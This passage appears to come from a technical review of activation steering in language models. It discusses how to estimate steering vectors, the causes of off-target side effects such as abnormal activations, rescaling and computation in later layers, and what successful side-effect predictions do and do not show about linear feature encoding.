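If R is 0.01 and n is 400, the cosine is about 0.87. A researcher can use this calculation to check whether she has enough examples. She cannot use R to detect contamination from Paris, however, because a correlated feature makes δ longer and so usually raises R. In the artificial data, the other features were independent of the concept, so this contamination could not occur.

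Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 between the ratio and the strength of the intended effect in six language models. They did not measure side effects. Their results suggest that steering may fail because the vector was badly estimated, and a defender of the hypothesis could easily mistake such a failure for interference.

### Other causes of side effects

A strong push can move the activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the answers remained coherent, which limited the push to at most 6 per cent of the average activation vector's length in Gemma-3-4B and 80 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. To distinguish this cause from interference, a researcher can halve the push. A side effect from interference should also halve, while damage from abnormal activations should shrink by more than half or vanish. Such damage should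 also occur when the push is reversed or replaced with a random vector of the same length.

Rescaling the activations has a similar effect even within the normal range. Suppose the activation vector has a length of 10, the push adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, and the model then rescales the result to length 10. Every feature that was already present shrinks by 29 per cent, so a reading of 1 falls to 0.71. The drop of 0.29 is nearly twice the typical shift from chance overlap, but it does not depend on overlap and occurs whether the push is positive or negative.

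Later layers can also produce side effects by computing something new from the edited activations. In one test by Miller and colleagues, the model was solving a problem about someone called Mike. When they replaced the SAE entry for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still calculated the right answer. The edit hadn't added a superhero to the activations, so the later layers apparently combined the aquarium feature with a context that called for a name.

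A researcher can check whether later layers contribute to a side effect by reading the affected feature at several layers. Interference shifts the feature's readout at the steered layer, and by the same amount on every text. If the readout changes only in later layers, or by amounts that depend on the text, those layers are at least partly responsible. Ong and colleagues found that their predictions improved when they mapped the vector to a later layer, so some of the side effects probably arose between the steered layer and that one.

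Finally, steering one behaviour may change another because the behaviours themselves are linked. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points, but a short answer has little room for examples, however the network stores the two behaviours. The simplest test is to ask for a short answer in the prompt, without steering. If the score for examples falls by as much, interference isn't needed to explain the drop.

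Ong and colleagues did not run this test but looked for links in unsteered answers. The main pattern in those answers' scores accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance, compared with 64 per cent among side effects. Answer length explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occurred together in unsteered text were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs. These results make it unlikely that the scoring rules created most of the side effects. Real links could still matter, because unsteered answers may vary much less than steered ones in how elaborate they are.

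### What a successful prediction shows

The formula for side effects always holds at the steered layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and adding s·aᵢ changes that sum by s(bⱼ·aᵢ) for any vectors aᵢ and bⱼ, including random ones. This would be true even in a network that stored nothing linearly, so confirming the formula at that layer shows only that the researcher added the vector correctly.

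Predicting a change in the model's behaviour is harder, because it depends on how later layers respond to the edit. But the output of any smooth function changes almost in proportion to a small enough change in its input, so reversing a small edit roughly reverses its effect. The nearly straight lines that Ong and colleagues found are therefore compatible with nonlinear encoding.

Even a correct prediction about which off-target concept will change may not distinguish interference between linear features from a circular encoding. Suppose a network places the days of the week evenly on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher adds the vector for Monday to the activations of a text about Wednesday. The sum points exactly towards Tuesday. Treating the days as seven linear features gives the same answer, because their vectors overlap. Tuesday's vector has a dot product of 0.62 with both Monday's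 and Wednesday's, so its readout is 1.25, while the readouts for Monday and Wednesday are both 0.78.

Probes trained on ordinary text provide somewhat better evidence. If such a probe predicts how steering changes a behaviour, the direction that carries information about the behaviour is probably related to what the model uses. The rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.34 in the three models modestly support this, though they are evidence about linear use more than linear storage.

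A stronger test compares steering with the natural occurrence of the same feature. If the network stores feature i linearly, its presence in a text adds zᵢ·aᵢ to the activations, exactly as steering would. Suppose a push of 10 units raises the readout of feature j by 3. Texts in which feature i naturally has a value of 1 should then have a readout for j that is 0.3 higher than otherwise identical texts without it. With a nonlinear encoding, the natural change could depend on the rest of the text and need not match the push. To run this test, the researcher would have to change feature i while keeping everything else in the text fixed, especially feature j, because related concepts usually occur together.
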